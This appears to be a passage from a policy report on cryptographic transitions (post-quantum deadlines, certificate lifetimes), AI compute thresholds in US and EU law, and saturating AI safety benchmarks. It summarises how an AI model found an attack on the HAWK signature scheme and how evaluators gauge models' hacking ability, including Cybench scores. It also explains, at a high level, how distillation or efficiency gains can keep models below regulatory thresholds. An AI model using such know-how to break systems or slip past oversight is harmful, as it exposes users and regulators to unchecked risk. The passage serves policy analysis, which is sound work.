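A protocol can support a new algorithm long before the programs that use the protocol do. Rameshan and Messmer (2026), in *An Assessment Framework for Application-Level Cryptographic Agility*, show this with one line of code that signs a log entry. The line locks in six choices, including the signature algorithm, the hash function and the source of random numbers. To change the algorithm, a company has to find and rewrite every such line, then test and reinstall the program.

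The two IBM researchers examined six common ways for programs to request encryption, including OpenSSL and Amazon's key-management service. All six required the developer to choose a specific algorithm when creating a key. None let an administrator use a policy to set the algorithm for every program, and none could move an existing key to a new algorithm. Google's Tink library let programs encrypt data without naming the algorithm each time, so part of the problem is solvable.

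Barker and colleagues want programs to leave these choices to a shared library under a central policy. The policy could, for instance, forbid encrypting with Triple DES but still allow decrypting old files. For systems that nobody can safely modify, they suggest putting a gateway in front to handle encryption.

### Certificates that expire sooner

Certificates are easier to retire than protocol versions or program code because they expire on a fixed date. Once certificate authorities have to use a new algorithm, the last certificate with the old one expires within one maximum lifetime. The CA/Browser Forum and the browser makers have shortened that lifetime several times. During the SHA-1 dispute, a Verizon manager described a bank with 35,000 certificates. The last column below shows how many that bank would have to replace on an average day.

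| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Replacements a day for 35,000 certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2015 | 60 months | 19 |
| April 2015 | 39 months | 29 |
| March 2018 | 825 days | 42 |
| September 2020 | 398 days | 88 |
| March 2026 | 200 days | 175 |
| March 2027 | 100 days | 350 |
| March 2029 | 47 days | 745 |

Shorter certificate lifetimes would make a ban on an algorithm take full effect much sooner. A SHA-1 certificate issued on the last day of 2015 could remain valid until March 2019. Under a 398-day limit, it would have expired by the start of February 2017, and under a 47-day limit, by mid-February 2016.

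The 398-day limit came about much as the end of SHA-1 did. In 2019 the browser makers in the Forum voted for a limit of about 13 months, but most certificate authorities voted against it and the proposal failed. Apple then announced that from September 2020 Safari would reject new certificates with longer lifetimes, and the authorities had to comply. In April 2025 the Forum adopted Apple's schedule for reducing the limit to 47 days, with no votes against.

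Operators objected to the extra work and the risk of failure. Visitors see an error when a website's certificate has expired, so more frequent renewals create more chances for a missed one to take a service offline. Some network equipment needs each new certificate installed by hand. A holiday freeze on system changes also takes up a much larger share of a 47-day certificate lifetime than of a three-year one.

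The browser makers' answer is to automate renewal. With the ACME protocol, software on a server proves that it controls the website's name, obtains a certificate, installs it and repeats the process before the certificate expires. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, has issued free 90-day certificates this way since 2015, and the method works on a very large scale. A company that has automated its renewals can also replace all its certificates quickly in an emergency. At 745 replacements a day, the bank would have little choice but to automate, and the schedule is partly meant to make manual renewal impractical.

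Automation does not help the owner of a device that cannot run the software. The owner can put the device behind a newer machine that handles the certificates, or use a private certificate authority, which the Forum's rules do not cover. The 47-day limit applies only to websites' own certificates, and intermediate certificates can still last for many years.

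## The move to quantum-resistant cryptography, 2016 to 2026

Researchers had publicly broken DES, MD5 and SSL 3.0 by the time browsers and federal agencies gave them up. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break RSA or Diffie-Hellman, but NIST has already standardised replacements and chosen the year after which it will disallow the older algorithms. Replacing them is also a much bigger job than the earlier changes, because almost every secure connection, certificate and software update depends on them.

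### What a quantum computer would break

A quantum computer calculates using the behaviour of very small physical systems, such as single atoms. It has no advantage at most tasks, but it would be extremely good at finding how often certain sequences repeat. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that this ability is enough to break RSA.

RSA is safe only while nobody can split a large public number into its two prime factors. The number 15 shows how Shor's method works. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat in a cycle of four. Raising 7 to half the cycle length gives 7^2, or 49. Of the numbers on either side of 49, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5. With a real RSA number, the cycle is so long that an ordinary computer could never find its length. A quantum computer could find it in a number of steps that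 grows roughly with the cube of the key length.

Longer keys therefore don't help much. Doubling the length of an RSA key would make a quantum attack only about eight times as much work, whereas adding a single bit to a cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key. Shor's method also breaks Diffie-Hellman and the elliptic-curve algorithms, which match RSA's strength with much shorter keys. Ciphers and hash functions are far less vulnerable to quantum attacks. In the draft of NIST's transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) expected AES and other such algorithms with at least 128 bits of strength to stay in use.

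Some data is already at risk because an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a capable quantum computer exists, which cryptographers call "harvest now, decrypt later". Moody and colleagues apply a rule called Mosca's theorem. If data must stay secret for *X* years and moving to new algorithms takes *Y* years, an organisation has to start before *X* + *Y* exceeds *Z*, the number of years until such a computer arrives.

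Suppose an agency finishes its move in 2035 and its records must stay secret for ten years. A quantum computer built before 2045 would expose some of them. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, cites experts who expect such a machine within 10 to 20 years, so this agency would probably be too late.

### The dates

NIST asked for candidate algorithms in December 2016, opening a public contest like the one it had run for AES. NIST (2024) published the first three standards on 13 August 2024. ML-KEM is for setting up keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for signatures. The contest took almost eight years, compared with almost five for AES. The new standards arrived 30 years after Shor published the weakness in the old algorithms.

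In its 2024 draft, NIST estimated that a standard takes 10 to 20 years to reach full use in real systems, which would mean 2034 to 2044. The main federal target, from a 2022 presidential memorandum, is 2035, close to the early end of that range.

NIST has changed its plan for the old algorithms twice. Its existing schedule would have disallowed algorithms with 112 bits of security, including 2,048-bit RSA, from January 2031. The 2024 draft only deprecated them from then, because users would be moving to quantum-resistant algorithms in the same years. Keeping the old date would have made many organisations switch to longer RSA keys and then replace RSA altogether a few years later.

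The draft left stronger keys fully acceptable until the end of 2035. When Moody announced it on a mailing list in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024), a reader, Mike Gardiner, replied that it seemed odd to treat an algorithm as acceptable until a few months before disallowing it. The final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), came out on 27 October 2026. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), it deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms at every approved key size after 2030. It disallows them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

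| Old public-key algorithms | Schedule before November 2024 | Draft, November 2024 | Final version, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112-bit strength, such as 2,048-bit RSA | Disallowed after 2030 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| 128-bit strength or more, such as 3,072-bit RSA | No end date | Disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |

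The most important federal systems have less time. An executive order of 22 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) requires them to use quantum-resistant key establishment by 31 December 2030 and quantum-resistant signatures by 31 December 2031. It also calls for a purchasing rule that would require government contractors to meet NIST's standards by the end of 2030. This rule could have more effect than the order's other provisions, because suppliers sell the same products to other customers.

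Two days later, Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, told agencies how to comply. They are to list their systems in 2026 and 2027, run pilots until 2028, move key establishment on priority systems by 2030 and signatures in 2031, and deal with the remaining systems by 2035. They must prioritize replacing or shutting down systems that cannot support the new algorithms. The 2035 stage is less firm because it depends on risk and on which products are on the market by then.

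Vought gave agencies 120 days to submit plans that followed NIST's transition document. The deadline fell on 22 October, five days before NIST published the final version, so agencies had to plan from a draft that it was about to tighten.

Federal agencies were poorly prepared, at least until recently. GAO examined 24 agencies and found that none had fully carried out three basic steps, including listing the cryptography they use and estimating the cost of the move. Agencies lacked experts, procedures for making the lists, and plans for testing. GAO first issued these findings in a restricted report in September 2025, so they describe agencies before the order. The government has estimated that the whole move will cost about $7.1 billion, not counting national security systems.

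Other governments have chosen similar dates. Under the European Union's June 2025 roadmap, member states should begin the move by the end of 2026, move high-risk uses by the end of 2030, and move as many other systems as feasible by 2035. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) lists milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems in Canada, Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare are aiming for 2029. Microsoft has warned that a capable quantum computer might appear within five years, much sooner than the forecasts GAO cites.

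These dates have mostly moved earlier, whereas the deadlines for 1,024-bit RSA and old TLS versions were postponed. But those older deadlines were postponed when they were close and large users were not ready, and the first of the new deadlines is still four years away. NIST warned, in a passage Coker quotes, that the deadlines "leave little margin".

### Hybrid key exchange

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Certain problems about finding points in these grids seem hard for both ordinary and quantum computers. But cryptographers have studied these problems for less time than factoring, and someone may still find a shortcut. If a website replaced the old key exchange with ML-KEM alone, the security of its key exchange would depend entirely on these newer problems.

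A hybrid key exchange uses both. Vought describes how this works in TLS 1.3, and the steps are roughly these:

1. The browser sends two public values in its opening message, one for an elliptic-curve exchange and one for ML-KEM.
2. A server that supports the hybrid replies to both.
3. Each side now computes two shared secrets, one from each method.
4. Each side joins the two secrets together and derives the keys for the conversation from the result.

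An attacker has to recover both secrets to read the conversation. If a quantum computer breaks the elliptic-curve part, ML-KEM still protects the data. If a mathematician breaks ML-KEM, the data is as safe as under the old method.

Hybrids need more computation and more code, which can introduce mistakes. NIST also expects most users to drop the older algorithm eventually, which means a second change. Vought calls hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and leaves the choice to each agency. Hybrids seem well worth using for key exchange on the web, because they add little work per connection and nobody can protect traffic after it has been recorded.

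### Why web traffic moved quickly

Cloudflare reported in early 2024 that nearly 2% of the TLS 1.3 connections to its network used quantum-resistant key exchange. By late October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic on its network did. The two figures measure slightly different things, but that can explain very little of the rise, most of which came before any government deadline.

TLS 1.3 made this possible because it negotiates the key exchange separately from the certificate, so adopting the hybrid does not require a new certificate. A browser can offer the hybrid alongside the old method, and a server that does not recognise the hybrid can choose the old one. Browser makers can therefore switch it on without cutting off older sites, as Google did in Chrome in 2024. When a company such as Cloudflare enables the hybrid on its servers, it covers a very large number of sites, and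 most of their owners need not do anything.

Upgrading also protects each connection immediately, whatever other sites do. Sites that left SHA-1 early did not have this incentive. Today's signatures still protect the negotiation against tampering, so an attacker recording traffic to decrypt later cannot force the two sides back to the old method.

Traffic figures probably overstate how widely the internet has adopted quantum-resistant key exchange, since a handful of companies carry so much of the traffic. A bank's internal systems or a hospital's devices may not support TLS 1.3, which the new key exchange requires. Federal agencies have until 2 January 2030 to support TLS 1.3.

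### Why signatures take longer

Replacing signature algorithms is less urgent because a signature that proves identity only has to be unforgeable when it is checked, such as when a browser connects to a website. The 2024 draft therefore let organisations keep using the old algorithms for this purpose until a capable quantum computer became available, when they would have to switch them off.

That last step is the difficult one. As with SHA-1, a site gains nothing from a new ML-DSA certificate while browsers still accept RSA ones. Certificate authorities also need to prepare new root and intermediate certificates well before the old, long-lived ones become dangerous.

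Some devices have to change sooner. A car or an industrial controller may check the signature on each software update with code that nobody can alter after manufacture. If the device will still be in use when quantum computers can forge those signatures, its maker has to build in a quantum-resistant check from the start.

The new signatures are also large. Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, lists a 3,072-bit RSA public key and its signature at 384 bytes each. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, the public key is 1,312 bytes and the signature is 2,420. Opening a website typically involves at least three signatures and two public keys, which total about 1.9 kilobytes with RSA and about 9.9 with ML-DSA. SLH-DSA signatures are larger still. The server has to send all this before the page can load, so operators have a reason to wait for something smaller.

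### The attack on HAWK

In 2022 NIST asked for more signature schemes. One candidate was HAWK, a lattice scheme with attractively small keys. It survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The report on the second round is dated 14 May 2026 (NIST, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*). In June the AI company Anthropic told HAWK's designers that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack.

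Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the attack uses a hidden symmetry, a way of rearranging HAWK's lattice that leaves it looking the same. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit such a symmetry if they could find it efficiently, but had not established whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Several copies of Claude worked on the problem together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, a second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

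Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The supervising researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

The expected number of steps needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic released a program that recovers a key in an expected 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would remove much of its appeal. HAWK was still a candidate when Anthropic published the attack on 28 July. No product used it, and the attack does not work on ML-DSA or other lattice schemes. *AI helps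 uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), published by Leiden University, where some of HAWK's designers are based, describes the finding as a sign of both AI's promise and the difficulty of making security last.

Claude also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but the attacker would still need the encrypted versions of 2^105 chosen messages, far more than anyone could collect. Claude made a much larger improvement to an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack needed about 2^86 steps, and Claude's runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

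### Timetables that assume slow cryptanalysis

HAWK-256 lost 26 bits of strength in less than a week of work. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, the same loss from cheaper hardware would have taken 39 years. NIST's schedules for key lengths give users years of notice because they are based on a gradual decline, but they can't be used to forecast a loss like this one.

SIKE, another candidate in NIST's contest, had already failed suddenly when an attack broke it in an hour on a laptop. NIST publishes candidates early so that people can find such flaws before anyone relies on the algorithms, as happened with HAWK. HAWK had also received much less scrutiny than AES and RSA, which have been studied for decades.

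A supervisor without specialist knowledge can now direct a serious attempt to break a cryptographic algorithm for about $100,000, less than half of what EFF spent on its DES machine in 1998, and can then use the same AI system on the next algorithm. Anthropic expects models to find weaknesses in many ciphers that are in use but have had little expert attention. Some of those ciphers may have no announced successor, and their users would get no notice.

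The dates for retiring RSA depend mainly on forecasts of quantum hardware and on how long organisations need to change their systems. Faster cryptanalysis makes it riskier to treat the new algorithms as a permanent replacement, but it does not make either date wrong. Hybrid key exchange limits the damage, although if ML-KEM failed, traffic recorded afterwards would again depend on the old algorithm alone. For signatures, SLH-DSA is a useful backup where products already support it, because it depends on hash functions rather than lattices. Vought wants all agency systems to be cryptographically agile by 2030, and agencies may need that agility to replace ML-KEM or ML-DSA as well as RSA.

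Checking attacks could become the slowest step. Claude found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to confirm because anyone could run the program and see whether it recovered a key. If models start producing many theoretical attacks, a standards body will sometimes have to decide whether to bring a deadline forward because of an attack that experts are still checking.

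## Compute thresholds in AI law, 2023 to 2026

NIST could publish expiry dates for key lengths years in advance because the minimum length only has to go up. A compute threshold may have to move up or down, and most lawmakers who included one in the first laws on advanced AI left any change to a later review.

### How 10^26 spread

In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No known model had used that many. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an Institute for Law & AI paper written about a year later, still put the most capable models at 5 × 10^25 operations or less. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set the threshold at 10^23, a thousand times lower.

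The order set 10^26 as an interim threshold and required the Commerce Department to replace it with technical conditions and update them regularly. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

By then other lawmakers had copied the placeholder. California's legislature used it in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and again in SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its main duties apply to companies that train models at this scale and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*.

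SB 53 then inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all enacted such laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has not enacted a threshold. The Great American AI Act is a draft, and in November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released an updated bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would set a federal minimum for AI legislation (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

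The European Union chose a lower threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", and the model's developer takes on extra duties because the model may pose a "systemic risk". This threshold covered models already in use. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

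| Measure | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement on 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26, plus a revenue test for the main duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 in the text passed in June 2025 | Signed in December 2025, amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
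| Illinois SB 315 | Framework similar to SB 53 | Enacted |

### Counting the models above the line

Grok-3, the first model known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, appeared a month after Trump revoked the executive order that introduced that threshold. It used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, so the largest training runs went from half the threshold to more than four times the threshold within a few months.

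Epoch AI lists 33 models that had probably used at least 10^25 operations by mid-2025, and another 22 that might have. It gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33, and its estimates exceed 10^26 only for Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative.

Outsiders cannot count these models very accurately, because most developers no longer publish the necessary information. Epoch AI calls only nine of its 33 estimates high-precision. For many of the others, it infers compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tried it on models whose compute it knew. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 × 10^25, could therefore easily be above or below 10^26. A regulator can ask the developer, but anyone else checking whether a company has declared its models correctly has to rely on estimates.

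In spring 2025, Epoch AI projected how many models would exceed the 10^26 compute threshold. Its central projection is about 30 models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment levels off after 2027, and 528 if AI turns out to be very profitable for many companies.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, reached their forecast in three steps:

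1. They projected the total computing power used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year.
2. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027 as companies spent more on running the models.
3. They divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest.

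This gave between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. The number of models added grows each year. The two forecasts are broadly compatible, but both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The database also misses many models well below the frontier, so the count for 10^25 is more likely too low than too high.

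A law could cover more or fewer models than these forecasts predict. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU does not regulate models that are only available elsewhere, such as in China, and that its rules may not apply to image and video generators. But the forecasts also leave out companies that modify someone else's model, and those companies may take on duties of their own.

A large number of models is also less of a burden if a few companies make most of them. A regulator reading 80 safety reports from ten developers will find many of them nearly identical. This is a good reason for SB 53's revenue test, which limits the number of companies covered and doesn't need changing each time one of them releases another model.

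### Models that a compute threshold misses

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *e* each year as training methods improve. After *t* years, matching a model that originally took 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / *e*^*t*. This reaches 10^25 when *e*^*t* = 10, so

*t* = 1 / log10(*e*).

If *e* is 3, *t* is about 2.1 years. In about March 2027, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model from early 2025 using 10^25 operations. SB 53 would not cover the new model, and the AI Act's presumption would not cover a matching model trained soon afterwards.

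Threefold a year is close to the usual estimate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At their range of 5 to 14 months, the tenfold drop would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years. They measured how well models predict text, and their data end before developers began training models to reason at length, so the current rate for practical tasks may well be faster.

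In a check of its own method, for example, Epoch AI estimated from test scores that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V2 model with 4.6 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek had used about 10^24. V2 was therefore several times more efficient than the comparison models, which were recent and already fairly efficient.

Distillation can also keep a model below the threshold. A developer has a large model produce answers and trains a smaller one to imitate them. The small model gets much of the benefit of the large model's training, but the computation used in that training doesn't count towards the small model's total. The AI Act's preamble does count the computation used to generate artificial training data, but this is usually a small amount. Generating a word fragment takes roughly two operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). A model with 500 billion parameters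 can therefore produce 100 billion fragments of training text with about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of a 10^26 threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

None of these thresholds count the computation a trained model uses to produce an answer. That computation has also made test scores a poor guide to training compute, so Epoch AI gives no training compute figure for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3.

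A single general threshold is also of little use for judging specialised models. Epoch AI looked for biology, audio and game-playing models above 10^25 and found none that developers had made public. Biden's order set a separate 10^23 threshold because of biological models, but that threshold ended with the order.

A compute threshold that misses a risky model does less harm if the law has another way to cover that model. The EU presumes that a model is risky if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold as risky, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It can consider the model's test results, number of users and training data quality. SB 53 has no such provision, so a model below 10^26 operations is outside the law however capable it is.

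### Statutes, agencies and an earlier threshold

The United States had already tried to regulate computers with a fixed number in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of supercomputers, defined by millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, and for several years afterward the controls were "ineffective at best". The power to change a number may therefore not be enough if the law still requires the regulator to use the same unit.

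A legislature can write a compute threshold into a statute or have an agency set it by regulation. A statute is harder to challenge in court and has more democratic legitimacy. An agency usually has more technical expertise and can act sooner, but in the United States it still has to publish a proposal, take and respond to comments, and publish a final rule, which takes from a few months to several years. White House review of important rules typically adds several more months. Congress can shorten these steps by law, and agencies can skip some of them in urgent cases.

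American agencies also now have less freedom to interpret old definitions. Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. In 2011, for example, a court let the Department of Energy decide that motors of up to three horsepower were "small electric motors", over manufacturers' objections. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so courts now decide what ambiguous laws mean. If Congress wants an agency to keep an AI threshold up to date, it should say so explicitly and specify whether the agency may replace compute with a different measure.

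Successive drafts of SB 1047 dealt with the ageing of its compute threshold in opposite ways. The version that California's Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second test would have kept the law from missing models that needed less compute as methods improved. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, the legislature replaced that test with a cost requirement, so the bill covered only models that exceeded the compute threshold and whose training compute cost more than $100 million.

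The cost requirement would have raised the threshold automatically. Suppose 10^26 operations initially cost exactly $100 million and the price of computing halves every 18 months. Five years later, $100 million buys 10^27 operations, and a model trained with an amount of compute between the two figures is no longer covered. This adjustment needs no vote or publication, so it avoids the delays common in legislatures and standards bodies. But it can only raise the threshold, which would have made the problem of missed models worse.

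The final SB 1047 would also have let a state agency choose a new compute figure from January 2027, with 10^26 remaining in force until it did. SB 53 leaves any change to the legislature, but directs the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year (Governor of California, 2025), with the first due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether the definition of a frontier model still fits models at the frontier.

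Changing the threshold will be slow even if everyone agrees. California bills normally take effect in the January after they pass, and a faster start usually needs a two-thirds vote, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. A new threshold recommended at the end of 2026 would therefore normally take effect in January 2028 at the earliest. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it would drop by two-thirds in the meantime.

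The threshold will matter more if California attaches more duties to it. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent audits and emergency shutdowns, among other things, and the state published its proposals in November. Covering an unimportant model puts little burden on a developer that only has to publish a document, but much more on one that also has to accept an independent monitor in its offices.

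### What the European Commission has done

The Commission has the strongest update power of these bodies. It can change the 10^25 figure by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents the member states) objects. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they have three months to object and can extend this by another three. The power runs until August 2029 and then renews for five years unless either institution opposes the renewal.

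Under the AI Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" amend the compute threshold in light of developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, but only "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The clause has the same weakness as the CA/Browser Forum's first rule on SHA-1, because it sets no date for a change and no measure of when one has become necessary.

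By July 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio and other researchers also supported revising the threshold, and wanted developers to have a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September. It preferred to keep the update separate from its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital laws, since it could change the threshold on its own.

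In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, presumably those the Commission uses to designate models below the threshold. If so, the Commission had decided to review the threshold before working on the main safeguard against missed models.

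Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. The EU's simplification law, adopted in July 2026, amended many parts of the AI Act and restated the Commission's power to change the threshold, but did not change the threshold itself. When the rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026), they still used a threshold that dates from 2023.

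The Commission could have changed the number in three to six months, but it had not done so when enforcement began, despite more than a year of requests. NIST was similarly slow to act on Triple DES, although it too could have changed its rule by publishing a document. Bertuzzi describes the Commission's problem as a conflict between keeping up with the technology and letting companies know what to expect. Changing the number just before enforcement would have disrupted companies that had already prepared. But a threshold that changed on a published schedule, like NIST's dates for key lengths, could have been both current and predictable.

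### Raise it, keep it or let it move

The model counts support France and Germany. If the threshold stays at 10^25, the EU will probably have well over a hundred models to supervise by the end of 2028, and many of them will be far behind the leaders. Epoch AI concludes from its projection that a regulator must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. But a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded all but two of the 25 models in Epoch AI's list that have a numerical estimate. It would also exclude later models that match those two with a tenth of the computation.

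Heim and Koessler would instead keep compute as an easy-to-apply first filter, since a developer can test a model's abilities only after training it. If the first duties are light, such as notifying the regulator and running some tests, covering too many models does little harm. Bengio's rebuttal mechanism fits this approach because it gives developers of harmless models a way to seek exemption. The AI Act already lets a developer argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, so Bengio was presumably proposing an easier route. This filter works only if the regulator has enough staff to carry out the second stage.

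The third possibility is a threshold that moves with the largest models. Kumar and Manning examined a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it covers a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a wide range of 6 to 35. Both main laws partly reflect this idea. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and SB 53 gives the Department of Technology the task of keeping the law's definition at the frontier. In practice, both laws still use a fixed number.

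There is a reasonable argument for letting older models drop out. The Institute for Law & AI compares this approach to American chemicals law, which requires a licence for substances that are not yet on the regulator's list. On this view, the newest models deserve special attention because nobody yet knows what they can do, and they need less once regulators understand them.

But a well-understood model can still be dangerous, and a moving threshold rises while such a model takes less and less compute to build. The table starts with Grok-3 in early 2025. It assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, the trend Epoch AI uses, and that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year.

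| Start of year | Threshold at a tenth of the largest run | Compute needed to match a 10^26 model from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 2026 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2027 | 9.7 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2028 | 4.5 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

By early 2027 a developer could match a 2025 model trained with 10^26 operations while using almost 90 times less compute than the moving threshold. If that level of ability was worth regulating in 2025, it should be exempt in 2027 only if people have learned to defend against it. A moving threshold also requires every developer to know the size of its competitors' largest training run, which most companies keep secret, so a regulator would have to collect the figures and publish a new threshold at set intervals.

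A moving threshold seems suited to deciding which developers should report on the newest and least understood models, because it keeps the number of developers manageable. It is a poor way to decide which models need safeguards against a known danger, such as help with making weapons. For that, the law needs either a fixed threshold low enough to cover efficient models or a test of what the model can do. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 came closest to the second option, since it tied coverage to the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. But it would have measured that performance with common benchmarks, which also go out of date.

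## Evaluation thresholds and tests that saturate, 2023 to 2026

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Since 2023, AI companies have used benchmarks and other tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. These tests measure danger more directly than training compute does, but some have gone out of date in little more than a year.

### From threat to safeguard

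Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the usual procedure for testing an existing model. It has four steps, shown here with an invented threshold for cyberattacks:

1. Evaluators identify a threat. For example, the model might help a criminal break into company networks.
2. They choose a test that stands in for the threat, such as a set of hacking puzzles.
3. They try to get the model to solve the puzzles, and compare its score with a threshold, say 80%.
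4. If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds a safeguard, such as checking the identity of everyone who wants to use the model for security work.

A model that scores 50% gets no extra safeguard, because the company infers that it could not carry out the real attack either.

Every step can go out of date. Criminals find new methods, and a model may be able to use one that no evaluator thought of. The puzzles no longer represent the threat once a model can break into networks using skills they don't test. A score becomes misleading when people get more out of the same model than the evaluators did. People also learn to get around safeguards, whose strength was already hard to judge. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts, who in autumn 2024 rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly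 agree). The statement that it was unclear which safeguards would be adequate averaged 1.13.

### Saturated tests

Cybench is a public set of 40 hacking puzzles from four competitions, and Anthropic tests its models on 35 of them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 100%, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cybersecurity chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the most capable models. Later that year, it reported Claude Mythos 5.1's results on harder tests, including ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

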